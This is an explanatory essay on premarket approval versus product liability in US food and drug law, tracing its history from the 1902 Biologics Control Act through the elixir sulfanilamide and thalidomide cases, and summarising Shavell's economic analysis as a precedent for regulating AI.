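# Premarket approval or liability after harm: food and drug regulation as a precedent for AI

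## Approval before sale and lawsuits after harm: what each requires

Premarket approval and product liability are two legal methods of controlling dangerous products. Premarket approval bars a company from selling a product until a regulator has reviewed evidence about it and approved it. Liability lets the company sell without prior approval, but it may have to pay damages to people the product injures. Lawyers use "ex ante regulation" for any control that applies before harm happens, including approval, safety standards and licenses, and "ex post liability" for the duty to pay afterward. American food and drug law has used both for decades. It has become a precedent in the debate over artificial intelligence, where some proposals would have a government agency review the most capable systems before release and others would rely on lawsuits against their makers.

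The economist Steven Shavell (2003), in *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law*, sorted legal controls by when they take effect, what form they take and who starts them. In a damages suit, a private person seeks payment after harm has occurred. In safety regulation, public officials can act before any harm, for example by barring a restaurant from opening until it passes inspection, or they can punish a violation whether or not it hurt anyone.

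### A sleeping capsule under an approval rule

Suppose a small company has developed an effective capsule for insomnia. Nobody yet knows that it also damages the liver of about one user in several thousand.

If the capsule counts as a new drug, the U.S. Code's *New drugs* section bars anyone from putting it into interstate commerce without an approval in effect. Congress first required evidence of safety before sale in 1938, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Drug Approval Process*. To produce the evidence, the company runs laboratory and animal tests and sends the results, with a plan for human trials, to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal agency that reviews drugs. If the agency does nothing, the company may start giving the capsule to volunteers thirty days later, but the agency can order a "clinical hold" if the risk to them is unreasonable.

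A company cannot sell a new drug until the FDA approves it. The company files an application with full reports of its studies, the ingredients, the manufacturing methods and the proposed label. The FDA then has 180 days to approve the application or offer the company a hearing. The company must provide "substantial evidence" that the drug works. The U.S. Code defines this as adequate and well-controlled investigations, including clinical ones, from which qualified experts could fairly conclude that the drug does what its label claims. One such clinical investigation with confirming evidence can be enough.

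The agency must refuse approval on safety grounds if the tests show that the capsule is dangerous, if they fail to show that it is safe, or if the agency has too little information to tell. The company therefore bears the burden of proof, meaning that it must supply the evidence and is refused approval if the evidence is missing.

A company that is refused approval can appeal to a federal court within 60 days, but the judges must accept the agency's findings of fact if substantial evidence supports them, so in practice the decision stays with the agency. If the agency runs late, the capsule stays off the market, because it cannot be sold until an approval takes effect.

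The agency can also withdraw its approval, after notice and a hearing, if liver injuries come to light once the capsule is on sale. If the hazard is imminent, the cabinet secretary above the agency can suspend sales at once.

### The same capsule under liability alone

Without an approval rule, the company can sell the capsule as soon as it is ready. It decides how much to test the capsule, and no outsider has to review the results. Courts become involved only if a user falls ill, suspects the capsule, finds a lawyer and sues.

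Her claim falls under tort law, the rules on compensation for wrongful injury, which are mostly state law and mostly made by judges. She has to gather the evidence, much of it from the company's own files and from expert witnesses whom she pays. A jury usually decides. Under the ordinary standard in American civil trials, she must show that each part of her claim is more likely true than not. That standard is easier to meet than a requirement for a set of well-controlled trials, but the company wins if the evidence is evenly balanced. If she blames her liver trouble on something else and never sues, nothing happens. Even if she wins, the court awards her money and the company can keep selling the capsule.

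She can frame the claim in more than one way. Negligence is liability only for harm that comes from a failure to take reasonable care. As the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) sets it out, she must prove that:

- the company owed her a duty of care;
- it breached that duty, say by noticing odd liver readings in an early study and not following them up;
- she suffered an injury that the law recognizes;
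- the breach caused the injury, in the sense that she would otherwise have escaped it and that the link is direct enough for a court to hold the company responsible.

Under strict liability, a plaintiff does not have to prove that the seller was careless. She must still show that a commercial seller sold the product, that it was defective when sold, and that the defect injured her. But the seller can lose even if it "has exercised all possible care", according to a 1965 text by the American Law Institute, reprinted in CALI's *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition*. The Institute is a private body whose "restatements" of the law have no force until courts adopt them, as most states did with this one. In May 2026 Maryland's Supreme Court confirmed, according to a case summary on Justia, that a plaintiff who claims strict liability for a defective design also need not prove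 that the defendant owed her a duty, though one who claims negligence or a failure to warn must.

The word "strict" is somewhat misleading, because a product is not defective merely because it hurts someone. Liability depends almost entirely on what counts as a defect, and the Institute's 1998 restatement lists three kinds.

A manufacturing defect is a departure from the intended design. If a batch of capsules leaves the factory with ten times the intended dose, it is defective no matter how careful the manufacturer was.

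If a drug's design is defective, every capsule has the defect. To prove a design defect, the plaintiff has to show that a reasonable alternative design, perhaps a lower dose, would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and that the capsule is not reasonably safe without that change.

A warning defect is a failure to give reasonable instructions or warnings about a foreseeable risk, such as the risk of taking the capsule with alcohol.

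The words "reasonable" and "foreseeable" in the 1998 definitions of design and warning defects bring back much of what strict liability was supposed to remove. A plaintiff relying on those definitions would struggle to win if nobody could have foreseen the liver damage. A review on Jotwell, a site where law professors discuss recent scholarship, says the 1998 text kept strict liability for manufacturing defects and set a lower, "reasonably safe" standard for the rest. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts* page notes that the text also has special rules for prescription drugs.

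States differ, however. In California, a plaintiff can argue that a product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, a test set out in the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1203. Strict Liability* (2025). Under another of the state's model jury instructions, jurors weigh a design's risks against its benefits. Once the plaintiff shows that the design caused harm, the maker has to prove that the benefits outweighed the risks.

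Strict liability is also a rule about products, a term that many courts long limited to tangible things. Some courts have recently applied the term to software, including a chatbot, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence in Health* (2026).

Proving a defect can be hard even when there is a broken part to examine. CALI reprints a Texas case about a new Ford pickup that lurched and hit two parked cars in June 1999. Both sides agreed that the rear axle assembly had broken apart, but they disagreed about whether this caused the crash or resulted from it. The jury sided 11 to 1 with the owner and awarded him $215,380. In 2007 the Texas Supreme Court ordered a new trial because the trial judge had not asked the jury whether the part deviated from Ford's specifications. In Texas, a plaintiff generally can't rely on a product's failure alone and has to identify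 a specific defect and rule out other causes. Someone who blames a drug for liver damage, which has many possible causes, would probably find that harder than the truck's owner did.

### Controls before sale, from weakest to strongest

Approval is the strictest of several controls a government can apply before harm happens. These controls differ in what happens if the regulator does nothing and in who bears the burden of proof.

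| Control | What the seller must do | If the regulator does nothing | Who must show what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Label the product, or register it | Sale goes ahead | Regulator must show that information is false or missing |
| Premarket notification | Inform the regulator and wait a fixed time | Sale goes ahead when the time is up | Seller gives grounds for thinking the product safe; regulator must find a reason to object |
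| Safety standard | Build the product to a set rule | Sale goes ahead | Regulator must show a violation |
| Licensing of firms | Get permission to operate | The firm stays closed | Firm must show that it is fit to operate |
| Premarket approval | Get permission for each product | The product stays off the market | Seller must show that the product is safe (and, for drugs, that it works) |

The ranking reflects how firmly each control holds a product back, not how much it costs. A demanding safety standard can be far more expensive to meet than a notification requirement. Licensing also differs from approval because it applies to the firm, so a restaurant that has passed its inspection can change the menu without asking anyone.

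A regulator can use several of these controls at once. The FDA's *How to Study and Market Your Device* describes requirements for medical devices that rise with the risk. An elastic bandage ordinarily needs no review before sale, but its maker must still follow labeling and manufacturing rules. Devices that sustain life or go inside the body generally need premarket approval. Nearly all makers must register their factories and list their devices with the agency, but this does not mean the agency has approved either.

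The sleeping capsule would meet a much weaker check if the law treated it as a dietary supplement. For an ingredient that was not on the American market before October 15, 1994, the company must notify the agency at least 75 days before sale. According to the FDA's *Dietary Supplement Labeling Guide* (2005), it must send a history of use or other evidence that the ingredient "will reasonably be expected to be safe". If the agency does not reply, the company may sell the product after the 75 days, but the lack of a reply is not a finding that the product is safe. So the seller supplies evidence here too, but weak evidence prevents the sale only if the agency acts on it.

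Food packaging rules show how much it can matter whether a product may be sold when the regulator hasn't acted. A company with a new plastic for food containers used to need the FDA's approval, usually through a petition that the agency was supposed to decide within 180 days. Decisions took two to four years on average because the agency lacked staff and money, according to *Fathoming Food Packaging Regulation Revisited*, an article on a law firm's site. In 1997 Congress made notification the main route, as the FDA (2002) explained in a later rule. A company now notifies the FDA and may sell the plastic if the agency doesn't object within 120 days, as the FDA's *About the FCS Review Program* page describes. If the agency falls behind, an approval requirement makes sellers wait and buyers go without, while a notification system lets products go on sale with whatever problems a proper review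 would have caught.

A procedure's official name is a poor guide to whether a company may sell its product if the regulator does nothing. Most moderate-risk medical devices reach the market through premarket notification, also called 510(k) after the section of the statute. The company may not sell the device until it receives a letter from the FDA finding it "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market, according to the agency's *Premarket Notification 510(k)* page. This makes the procedure a form of approval in the sense used here, though a light one, because the comparison with an older device does not usually require clinical data, as the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of Medical Devices* explains.

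### Fines and recalls

Fines and recalls also come after sale, but they are distinct from liability. The state imposes a fine for breaking a rule and keeps the money. In Shavell's example, the state can fine a hotel that operates without the sprinklers a regulation requires, even if there is never a fire. Damages go to the victim, and their size depends mainly on the injury, including pain and suffering, although courts sometimes add punitive damages for especially bad conduct.

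In a recall, a company takes back its product. An agency may order this, but more often it presses the company to act voluntarily. If the FDA learned of the liver injuries and had the capsules pulled from pharmacies, the recall would protect future users but would not compensate the woman who was already ill. Her lawsuit could win her compensation while leaving the capsules on sale.

Private people have one way to act before harm occurs, by asking a court for an injunction, an order to stop a dangerous activity. Shavell points out that this suits dangers ordinary people can recognize for themselves, such as vicious dogs or noxious smells, but it is not much use against a liver toxin that no one knows about.

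### The question between them

The central question is which system prevents more harm relative to the money spent and the benefits lost, and when a country needs both. Shavell measures the benefit people get from an activity, minus the harm it does and the expense of enforcing the law, so a useful capsule that never reaches the people who need it counts as a loss, as does a damaged liver. Shavell's earlier paper, *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983), made the choice depend on who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run. Those conditions can favor different systems for the same product, and the law can apply both, since the makers of many regulated products also face tort suits when somebody gets hurt.

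## How American food and drug law came to require approval

In 1900 an American company could sell a new medicine without showing it to any federal official. Congress changed this in steps over about the next ninety years, though the last step loosened the requirements. Seven statutes matter most.

| Law | Products | If the government did nothing | Who had to show what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biologics Control Act, 1902 | Vaccines, serums, antitoxins | The maker stayed unlicensed and could not sell | Maker: that its plant was fit to operate |
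| Pure Food and Drug Act, 1906 | Food and drugs | Sale went ahead | Government: that the product was adulterated or mislabeled |
| Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, 1938 | New drugs | Sale went ahead after 60 days | Maker: that the drug was safe |
| Food Additives Amendment, 1958 | New food additives | The additive stayed off the market | Maker: that the additive was safe |
| Drug Amendments, 1962 | New drugs | The drug stayed off the market | Maker: that the drug was safe and worked |
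| Medical Device Amendments, 1976 | Medical devices | It depended on the device's class | Maker, for the riskiest class: that the device was safe and worked |
| Dietary Supplement Health and Education Act, 1994 | Vitamins, herbs and similar products | Sale went ahead | Government: that the product was unsafe |

### Vaccines in 1902, labels in 1906

In 1901 St. Louis was using a horse's blood to make antitoxin for diphtheria, a common cause of death in children. The horse caught tetanus, and two officials released some of its serum when they should have destroyed it. Thirteen children who received the serum died of tetanus, according to the FDA's *Science and the Regulation of Biological Products*. Soon afterward, contaminated smallpox vaccine killed nine children in New Jersey.

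Congress responded with the Biologics Control Act. From August 1903, makers of vaccines and serums needed a federal license, which they had to renew every year and which the government could suspend or revoke. They also had to admit inspectors. Congress may have chosen to license the producers because the antitoxin was a good medicine and the fault lay in one bad batch.

The Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906 covered far more products, but with much weaker controls. It followed years of magazine exposés of quack medicines, and Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle*, about the Chicago meat industry. The Act made it a crime to ship adulterated or misbranded food or drugs across state lines, and required labels to disclose alcohol, opium, cocaine and several other substances. But sellers did not have to test their products. The government had to find a violation after the product was on sale and prove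 it in court. The Act's largest gap, which the law professor David Cavers pointed out in his paper *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938*, was that it did not ban harmful drugs. Cavers had advised the Department of Agriculture on a replacement for the Act. Under the 1906 law, a company could legally sell a lethal drug if it matched its declared strength and carried no false label.

The Supreme Court read even the ban on false labels narrowly. A man named Johnson sold tablets and tonics as "Dr. Johnson's Mild Combination Treatment for Cancer", with labels that said the 1906 Act guaranteed them. Prosecutors charged that he knew his claims were false. In *United States v. Johnson* (1911), Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote for the majority, over three dissents, that "misbranded" referred to a product's identity, meaning what was in the bottle and perhaps how strong or pure it was, so the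 Act did not cover a false promise to cure cancer. Holmes doubted that Congress had meant to set official standards "in regions where opinions are far apart".

Congress responded the next year with the Sherley Amendment, which banned "false and fraudulent" claims of a cure, and the U.S. Supreme Court upheld it in *Seven Cases v. United States* (1916). The word "fraudulent" meant that the government now had to prove the seller intended to deceive, so a seller who believed in his own remedy did not violate the amendment. The producer of Banbar, an extract of horsetail weed sold for diabetes, stood trial under the amendment and won. Banbar was harmless in itself, but Cavers observed that a diabetic who took it in place of insulin would die as surely as if it were poison.

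### Elixir Sulfanilamide, 1937

By 1937 Congress had been considering a stronger law for four years, but none of the drafts would have required companies to clear a new drug with the government before selling it.

Sulfanilamide was a valuable new treatment for streptococcal infections, and doctors had used it safely as a tablet and a powder. In June 1937, a salesman for the S. E. Massengill Company, a drug maker in Bristol, Tennessee, reported that customers in the South wanted it as a liquid. The company's chief chemist, Harold Cole Watkins, found that it would dissolve in diethylene glycol, a chemical normally used as antifreeze. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) reports that the company's laboratory checked the mixture for flavor, appearance and fragrance, and that the company then sent out 633 shipments. It ran no toxicity tests, because the law did not require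 any. Diethylene glycol destroys the kidneys, which a few animal tests or a search of the medical journals would have revealed.

The first shipments went out in early September. On October 11 the American Medical Association heard from doctors in Tulsa that patients were dying, and its laboratory identified the solvent as the poison. The FDA learned of the deaths from a New York physician on October 14. Massengill had already telegraphed more than a thousand salesmen, druggists and doctors, asking them to return the product but not telling them that it could kill. It sent a blunter message when the FDA insisted.

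Nearly all of the FDA's 239 inspectors and chemists joined the search for the bottles. Records were poor, and one prescription in East St. Louis identified the patient only as "Betty Jane, 9 months old". In South Carolina, an inspector found a bottle, still a quarter full, on the fresh grave of a lumber mill worker. The searchers recovered 234 gallons and a pint out of 240 gallons, so less than six gallons caused all the harm. In *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*, Akst counts 71 adults and 34 children among the dead. Earlier tallies were lower; Cavers gave a range of 73 to somewhat over 90.

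The agency had no power to seize a drug for being poisonous. It could act only because the product was misbranded, since "elixir" properly means a solution in alcohol and this one contained no alcohol. Ballentine notes that if Massengill had called it a "solution", the agency would have had no case and many more people would probably have died.

The criminal penalties were small. Samuel Massengill, the owner, pleaded guilty, and two notices in the National Library of Medicine's *Adulteration and misbranding of Elixir Sulfanilamide* record fines of $16,800 and $9,300. *Elixir sulfanilamide scandal* (Buratovich, 2022) reports 174 counts, so the fines came to exactly $150 a count, or about $250 for each person who died.

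The families got more by suing. In the fall of 1937 Time's *Medicine* column noted that no law made a druggist answer to the federal government for selling untested drugs, but that relatives of the dead could claim damages. It predicted Massengill's "probable ruin". The company began settling that December, and Time reported that the highest payment so far was $2,000. By October 1938, Time reported, the families had collected more than $150,000 in all. Buratovich puts the eventual total above half a million dollars but cites no source. If he is right, the suits cost the company nearly twenty times as much as the fines, or close to $5,000 a death.

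The company never admitted liability. Massengill said publicly that he and his chemists "not once could have foreseen" the result, a weak defense when published studies had already reported the danger. Watkins killed himself. The firm's sales fell for a few years, but after the Second World War it grew larger and more profitable than before, according to *Elixir*, Wade's (2015) review of Barbara Martin's book on the case. Liability did compensate families, perhaps quickly by the standards of such cases. But the same threat of lawsuits had not persuaded the company to pay for a test on a few animals in the summer of 1937.

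### The sixty-day rule of 1938

The disaster led Congress to add a section on new drugs to the pending bill. Senator Royal Copeland of New York, a physician, proposed an approval requirement, which would have banned any drug not generally recognized as safe unless its packer held an official finding that it was "not unsafe for use". The Senate passed his proposal without debate in May 1938, but according to Cavers, the final Act used a House version that worked differently.

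Under the *Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act* (1938), a company had to file an application much like today's, but with evidence of safety only. The application took effect on the sixtieth day, and sales could begin, unless the Secretary of Agriculture, whose department then included the FDA, postponed the date or refused the application. He could postpone it until no later than 180 days after filing. After offering the company a hearing, he had to refuse the application if he found any of the safety grounds for refusal that still apply today, including inadequate tests or a lack of proof that the drug was safe.

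The Act therefore put the burden of proof on the company but left it to the agency to block a drug. A missing test was reason enough to do so, but only if an official noticed the omission and objected in time. In the terms used earlier, this was premarket notification, though with unusually broad grounds for objecting.

The Act exempted drugs already on sale under the 1906 law from review, as long as their labels kept the same claims about their use. It did not require companies to show that a drug worked. It also required the Secretary to exempt drugs "intended solely for investigational use" by qualified experts, but did not specify what a company had to do before giving such a drug to patients.

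### Thalidomide and Frances Kelsey

In September 1960 the William S. Merrell Company applied to the FDA to sell thalidomide, a sedative already in wide use in Europe. The agency assigned the application, her second, to Frances Oldham Kelsey, a physician and pharmacologist who had just joined. Kelsey recalled that her supervisors thought a sleeping pill would make an easy start, in an autobiography quoted in *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026) by the Washington public broadcaster WETA.

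Kelsey was unimpressed by Merrell's evidence but had no proof that the drug did harm. The 1938 Act allowed her to refuse an application if the company had failed to prove the drug safe, although Scientific American's *Was Thalidomide Safe?* holds that she could do so only by proving it unsafe. She did not need to issue a formal refusal. She told Merrell that its application was incomplete, and each time the company sent more material, a new sixty-day period began.

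In December 1960 the *British Medical Journal* printed a letter from Leslie Florence, a doctor whose patients had developed painful tingling in their arms and feet after long use of thalidomide. Kelsey wrote to Merrell in May 1961 that the applicant had to supply proof that the drug was safe, and that the company seemed to have known about the nerve damage and had not been open about it. Joseph Murray, Merrell's contact with the agency, telephoned her superior to complain that her letter was "somewhat libelous", according to UChicago Medicine's *How a courageous physician-scientist saved the U.S. from a birth-defects catastrophe*, but her superior backed her.

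The nerve damage also led Kelsey to ask for evidence that the drug would not harm a fetus. Merrell answered that a warning label could address these risks. In September it pushed again for a decision because it wanted the drug on sale by Christmas, the best season for sedatives. On November 29, 1961, the German developer, Grünenthal, told Merrell that it was withdrawing thalidomide in Germany because the drug was suspected of injuring babies in the womb, as Scientific American's *Where Did All the Thalidomide Pills Distributed in the U.S. Go?* recounts. Kelsey had held up the application for fourteen months. Elsewhere, thousands of children were born with missing or shortened limbs.

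The United States avoided most of the harm, but Merrell had given thalidomide pills to American doctors under the exemption for investigational drugs, and the FDA linked the drug to 17 births of deformed infants in the country.

### Why a near miss about safety produced a rule about efficacy

The requirement to prove that drugs work did not originate with thalidomide. Thalidomide was an effective sedative, so such a requirement would not have stopped it, and the existing safety rule had already done so.

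Since the late 1950s, Senator Estes Kefauver of Tennessee had held hearings on drug companies' high prices, their advertising and the weak evidence that many of their products worked. His bill had stalled by the summer of 1962, when newspapers reported the Kelsey story and President Kennedy warned Americans that they might have thalidomide at home. Congress revived the bill, added provisions drafted by the FDA, dropped Kefauver's price controls, and passed it unanimously on October 2.

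The argument for including efficacy was still a serious one. As the FDA later put it, "no drug is truly safe unless it is also effective", because every drug carries some risk and a useless one has no benefit to offset it. The Banbar case is an example.

The *Drug Amendments of 1962* changed a few words in the section on new drugs. The 1938 text had required an application to be "effective", and the new text required "an approval of an application". Since then, a drug has had to stay off the market even if the government misses its 180-day deadline. If Kelsey had fallen ill in the fall of 1960 and left Merrell's thalidomide application unread, the company could have started selling the drug in November under the 1938 rule, but the 1962 rule would have made it wait for approval.

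The amendments also raised the standard of evidence. To show that a drug worked, companies now needed "substantial evidence" from well-controlled investigations, which is still the standard. Testimonials from doctors were no longer enough. The American Medical Association and other private bodies had until then maintained voluntary standards for testing, and the FDA increasingly took over that work.

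Other changes dealt more directly with the kind of danger thalidomide had exposed. The government could now require a company to report its animal tests before giving an experimental drug to patients. It could also require the company to make sure that doctors obtained patients' consent, though doctors could skip this when they judged it unfeasible or against the patient's interests. Once a drug was approved, the company also had to keep records of what happened to patients who took it.

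The efficacy rule also applied to drugs already on the market. During the 1960s, government contractors re-examined drugs introduced between 1938 and 1962, according to the Neal Museum's *Drug Regulation in the United States Part II* (2024). The FDA says thousands of prescription products have since left the market for lack of evidence or changed their labels. Fewer new drugs appeared in the years after 1962, and economists still disagree about how much of the decline the law caused.

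### Medical devices, 1976

For medical devices, the 1938 Act had prohibited only adulteration and misbranding. Its section on new drugs did not apply to devices, so a company could sell a new implant without any review.

The Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive placed in the womb, changed this after it went on sale in 1971. Users suffered pelvic infections, and some miscarried or died. *From Accutane to Zonite* (2017), a history of dangerous products by the American Association for Justice, a trial lawyers' group, lists it between thalidomide and the Medical Device Amendments.

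Medical devices range from tongue depressors to heart valves, and thousands were already in use, so the 1976 law sorted them into three classes instead of applying the drug rules to all of them. Class I devices need only general controls, such as honest labels and sound manufacturing. Class II devices must also meet requirements written for their type. Class III devices sustain life, are implanted in the body or carry a serious risk, and they generally need premarket approval, which requires evidence that they are safe and effective.

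A new device falls into Class III automatically unless it qualifies for the 510(k) route, which relies on comparison with an older device. That route meant a company didn't have to prove again that an ordinary syringe was safe, and it kept new entrants from facing a heavier burden than firms whose products predated the law. Its weakness is that the older device may never have had a safety review, and a newly cleared device can serve as the comparison for the next one.

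Under the 1976 law, companies using this route only had to give the FDA 90 days' notice before sale. In 1990, Congress began requiring them to wait for the agency's agreement. It had made the same change for drugs in 1962.

### Food took a different path

No one needs federal approval to sell a new soup or breakfast cereal. The maker is responsible for its safety, and the government can act if the food turns out to be adulterated. Approving every recipe would be unworkable, and people have eaten most ingredients for generations.

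Congressional hearings in the early 1950s showed that companies were adding hundreds of new chemicals to food with little testing, and in 1958 Congress passed the Food Additives Amendment. A company that wants to use a new additive must petition the FDA and show that the additive is safe for its intended use. The amendment's Delaney Clause bars any additive found to cause cancer in people or animals. Like the Drug Amendments of 1962, the 1958 law keeps a product off the market until the FDA acts, but it does not require proof that the additive improves the food.

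Congress then exempted any substance that qualified experts "generally recognized as safe" (GRAS). Their recognition must rest on scientific evidence or, for substances in use before 1958, on common experience. Congress meant to spare ingredients such as salt, vinegar and baking powder from the petition process.

The 1938 Act had defined a new drug in almost the same words, as one that experts do not generally recognize as safe. After 1962, the drug exemption also required experts to recognize that the drug worked, and in 1973 the Supreme Court held that this recognition must rest on the same kind of controlled studies that approval requires. Drug companies then had little to gain by claiming the exemption. For food, however, the exemption became the main way to avoid approval, because the 1958 law does not say who decides whether experts agree.

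In practice the company can decide. It defines how much of the substance it will use and in which foods, estimates how much people will eat, and collects the published studies. It usually pays a panel of experts to review the file and conclude that specialists would generally consider the use safe. It can then start selling the substance without telling the FDA that it exists. A company that wants reassurance can send the agency a notice under a voluntary program, proposed in 1997 and made final in 2016, in the hope of receiving a "no questions" letter. If the review goes badly, the company can ask the FDA to stop evaluating the notice, and it may still sell the substance if it still concludes that the use is safe.

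A company can therefore maintain that experts generally recognize an ingredient as safe even when the FDA has never heard of it. The FDA can challenge that conclusion only after it learns of the ingredient, sometimes through reports of injuries. In 2022, hundreds of people reported falling ill after eating a lentil product that contained tara flour, made from the seeds of a South American tree. Two years later, the agency concluded that the flour was not generally recognized as safe and was therefore an unapproved additive.

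In March 2025 Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the secretary of Health and Human Services (HHS), directed the FDA to explore a rule to end this self-certification. The government's regulatory agenda, published that September, listed a proposed rule that would make GRAS notices mandatory. The FDA would then know what companies are putting in food, which would be a considerable change, but notification is still weaker than approval. The exemption itself is in the statute, so only Congress can remove it.

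Congress moved away from premarket approval for dietary supplements. In the early 1990s the FDA was planning stricter control of vitamins and herbal products, and manufacturers and their customers protested to Congress in large numbers. The 1994 law took dietary ingredients out of the definition of a food additive, so they need no petition. It also requires the government to prove its case when it claims in court that a supplement is unsafe. Apart from the 75-day notice for new ingredients, supplement makers today are regulated roughly as drug makers were in the 1920s, though with better rules on labels and manufacturing. The FDA did not ban ephedra, a stimulant in weight-loss pills, until 2004, after years of reports of strokes and deaths.

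### Did the disasters make the law?

The usual account of this history describes a series of disasters, each followed by public anger and a stronger law. *The Role of the Food and Drug Administration in Drug Development*, for example, attributes the 1938 Act to a public outcry over the elixir.

Cavers, who saw the legislative process from inside, remembered it differently. He wrote that there was seldom reason to doubt that some law would pass, although five years and a day passed between the first bill and the final vote. The public was hardly involved. The *New York Times* put the bill on its front page only once, to report a disturbance in the Senate galleries. Five months after the Act became law, consumer groups were still writing to the FDA to ask about the bill's progress.

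Senior FDA officials helped draft the original bill and supplied most of the ideas. Federal law forbade them to spend public money on lobbying, so they assembled an exhibit of dangerous and worthless products, which a columnist named the "Chamber of Horrors". The FDA had also begun to worry about sulfanilamide before the elixir existed. The American Institute of the History of Pharmacy's *Sulfanilamide and the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act* describes a survey of manufacturers in the summer of 1937 and an outline for regulating the drug, which came too late.

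In *Reputation and Power* (2010), the political scientist Daniel Carpenter argues that the FDA's power came as much from its reputation among scientists, doctors and politicians, which its officials worked to build, as from its statutes. By his account, the agency's reviewers were already considering whether drugs worked in the 1950s, because they could not judge a drug's risks without knowing its benefits. The 1962 amendments wrote this practice into law and greatly strengthened it. This helps explain why Congress could write an efficacy rule so quickly after a scandal about safety.

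Industry also shaped the law, mostly by weakening it. Cavers thought that companies could have fought harder in the 1930s but feared that an outright victory would make customers distrust them, so they bargained over the details instead. Soap makers had soap excluded from the definition of cosmetics. Hair-dye makers kept certain harmful dyes legal if the label warned of skin irritation and said that use on the eyelashes could cause blindness. Apple growers, angry about limits on lead arsenate residues, won broader rights to challenge regulations in court. Cavers saw a few branches of the trade that stood to gain from higher standards, but he judged that their fear of new burdens outweighed this. Some economists, by contrast, suspect that established firms welcome strict regulation because it keeps out competitors.

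Cavers had helped to draft the bill and acknowledged that he was not neutral, which makes one of his concessions more telling. He credited the agency and its allies in Congress with most of the Act, but held the elixir "directly responsible" for the section on new drugs. He also thought the deaths might well have happened even if one of the earlier bills had passed. The drafters' task had been to revise the law within the existing system of policing after the event. Looking back, Cavers judged that Congress would not have accepted a licensing system, and he doubted that anyone at the time knew how to run one. So a new law was coming in any case, but without the elixir it would probably have left out the section that later became the approval system.

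The disasters may not prove that approval was necessary. Any enforceable duty to test on animals would have prevented the elixir deaths, even if companies had not needed an official's permission to sell. Thalidomide makes a better case for review before sale, because it injured far more people in Germany and Britain, where it was on general sale, than in the United States in the same years. But Kelsey held the drug back because its file was poor, not because she had discovered the birth defects. The decisive evidence came from countries where people were already taking it.

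## The economic case for each method

Massengill knew it could be sued if its elixir hurt people, but it still sold the elixir without testing it. Economists have tried to work out when the threat of lawsuits makes a company careful and when it is better for a government to act before the sale. The usual starting point is Shavell's *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, published in the *Journal of Legal Studies* in 1984.

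1. The law should minimize the sum of three costs: precautions, the harm that happens in spite of them, and the running of the legal system.
2. A company takes a precaution if it expects to save more in damages than the precaution costs.
3. Suppose that a company understands the risk, can pay for any harm it does and is sure to face a suit. Liability then makes it bear the whole harm, so it chooses the right precautions without any official having to understand its business.
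4. If one of those conditions fails, the company will often take too little care.
5. A regulator can order a precaution however poor the company is and however unlikely a suit. But the regulator must know which precautions are worth ordering, and enforcement costs money whether or not an accident ever happens.

The choice therefore turns on knowledge, ability to pay, the chance of a suit and running costs.

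### When a precaution pays

A company under strict liability takes a precaution only if:

(fall in the probability of harm) × (chance that the company has to pay) × (the smaller of the harm and its assets) ≥ cost of the precaution

The left side of the condition is the amount the company expects to save in damages. The condition follows from the model in Shavell (1983), *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, a companion to the main argument. In that model, a company minimizes its spending on care plus the damages it expects to pay.

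Suppose an accident would do $100 million of harm and the company responsible has $10 million in assets. A precaution costing $500,000 would cut the probability of the accident from 2% to 1%. This would save society an expected $1 million, twice the cost of the precaution. But the company can lose at most $10 million, so even if an accident were certain to lead to a suit, the precaution would save it an expected $100,000. Since that is less than the precaution costs, the company skips it.

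The table varies the figures but keeps the same precaution.

| Harm | Company's assets | Chance it has to pay | Society's gain | Company's gain | Does the company take the precaution? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $10 million | 100% | $1 million | $0.1 million | No, though it should |
| $100 million | $100 million | 100% | $1 million | $1 million | Yes, as it should |
| $100 million | $100 million | 25% | $1 million | $0.25 million | No, though it should |
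| $10 billion | $10 million | 100% | $100 million | $0.1 million | No, though it should |
| $20 million | $100 million | 100% | $0.2 million | $0.2 million | No, and it should not |

### Companies with too little to lose

A party is judgment-proof if its assets are too small to pay for the harm it may cause. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, pointed out that someone with $30,000 will treat a possible judgment of $100,000 the same as one of $30,000. Such people take too little care, and they also enter businesses they ought to stay out of. Suppose a company with $10 million in assets skips a precaution and does an expected $2 million of harm, but expects to pay only $0.2 million in damages. It will stay in business for a profit of $0.3 million before damages, which is far less than the harm it does. Shavell's example is an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds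 a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses.

The problem is milder under negligence. A company that takes reasonable care owes nothing, so the precaution eliminates its 2% chance of losing its assets. Under strict liability, the precaution only reduces that chance to 1%. On the figures above, a company therefore needs $50 million in assets to have a financial reason to take the precaution under strict liability, but only $25 million under negligence. This assumes that the court knows which precautions are reasonable, but liability was supposed to work without officials having to know that.

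Even a rich food or drug company may be unable to pay for the harm it causes, because its ability to pay depends on its assets relative to that harm. Glaeser and Shleifer (2001) objected in *The Rise of the Regulatory State* that if regulation exists because defendants can't pay, the United States should have relied more on lawsuits as its companies grew in the late nineteenth century, but it relied on them less. However, a company that sells to a whole country can also do far more harm than a village druggist. Shavell noted that spoiled food or a drug with bad side effects could exhaust even a large enterprise's assets if enough people consumed it. A rich company can also put a dangerous product into a subsidiary with few assets, and victims can then reach the parent's money only if a court agrees to disregard the separation between the two.

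### What the regulator does not know

A regulator could order the $0.5 million precaution. But if an accident at a second company would cause only $20 million of harm, and the regulator cannot tell the two companies apart, a uniform rule would make the second company spend $0.5 million for a gain of $0.2 million.

The rule may still be worth having. It produces a net gain of $0.5 million at each dangerous company and a net loss of $0.3 million at each safer one, so it does more harm than good only if there are more than five safer companies for every three dangerous ones. If both kinds of company could pay for the harm they caused and were sure to be sued, liability would lead the dangerous ones to take the precaution and the safer ones to skip it, and no one would need to know how many there were of each.

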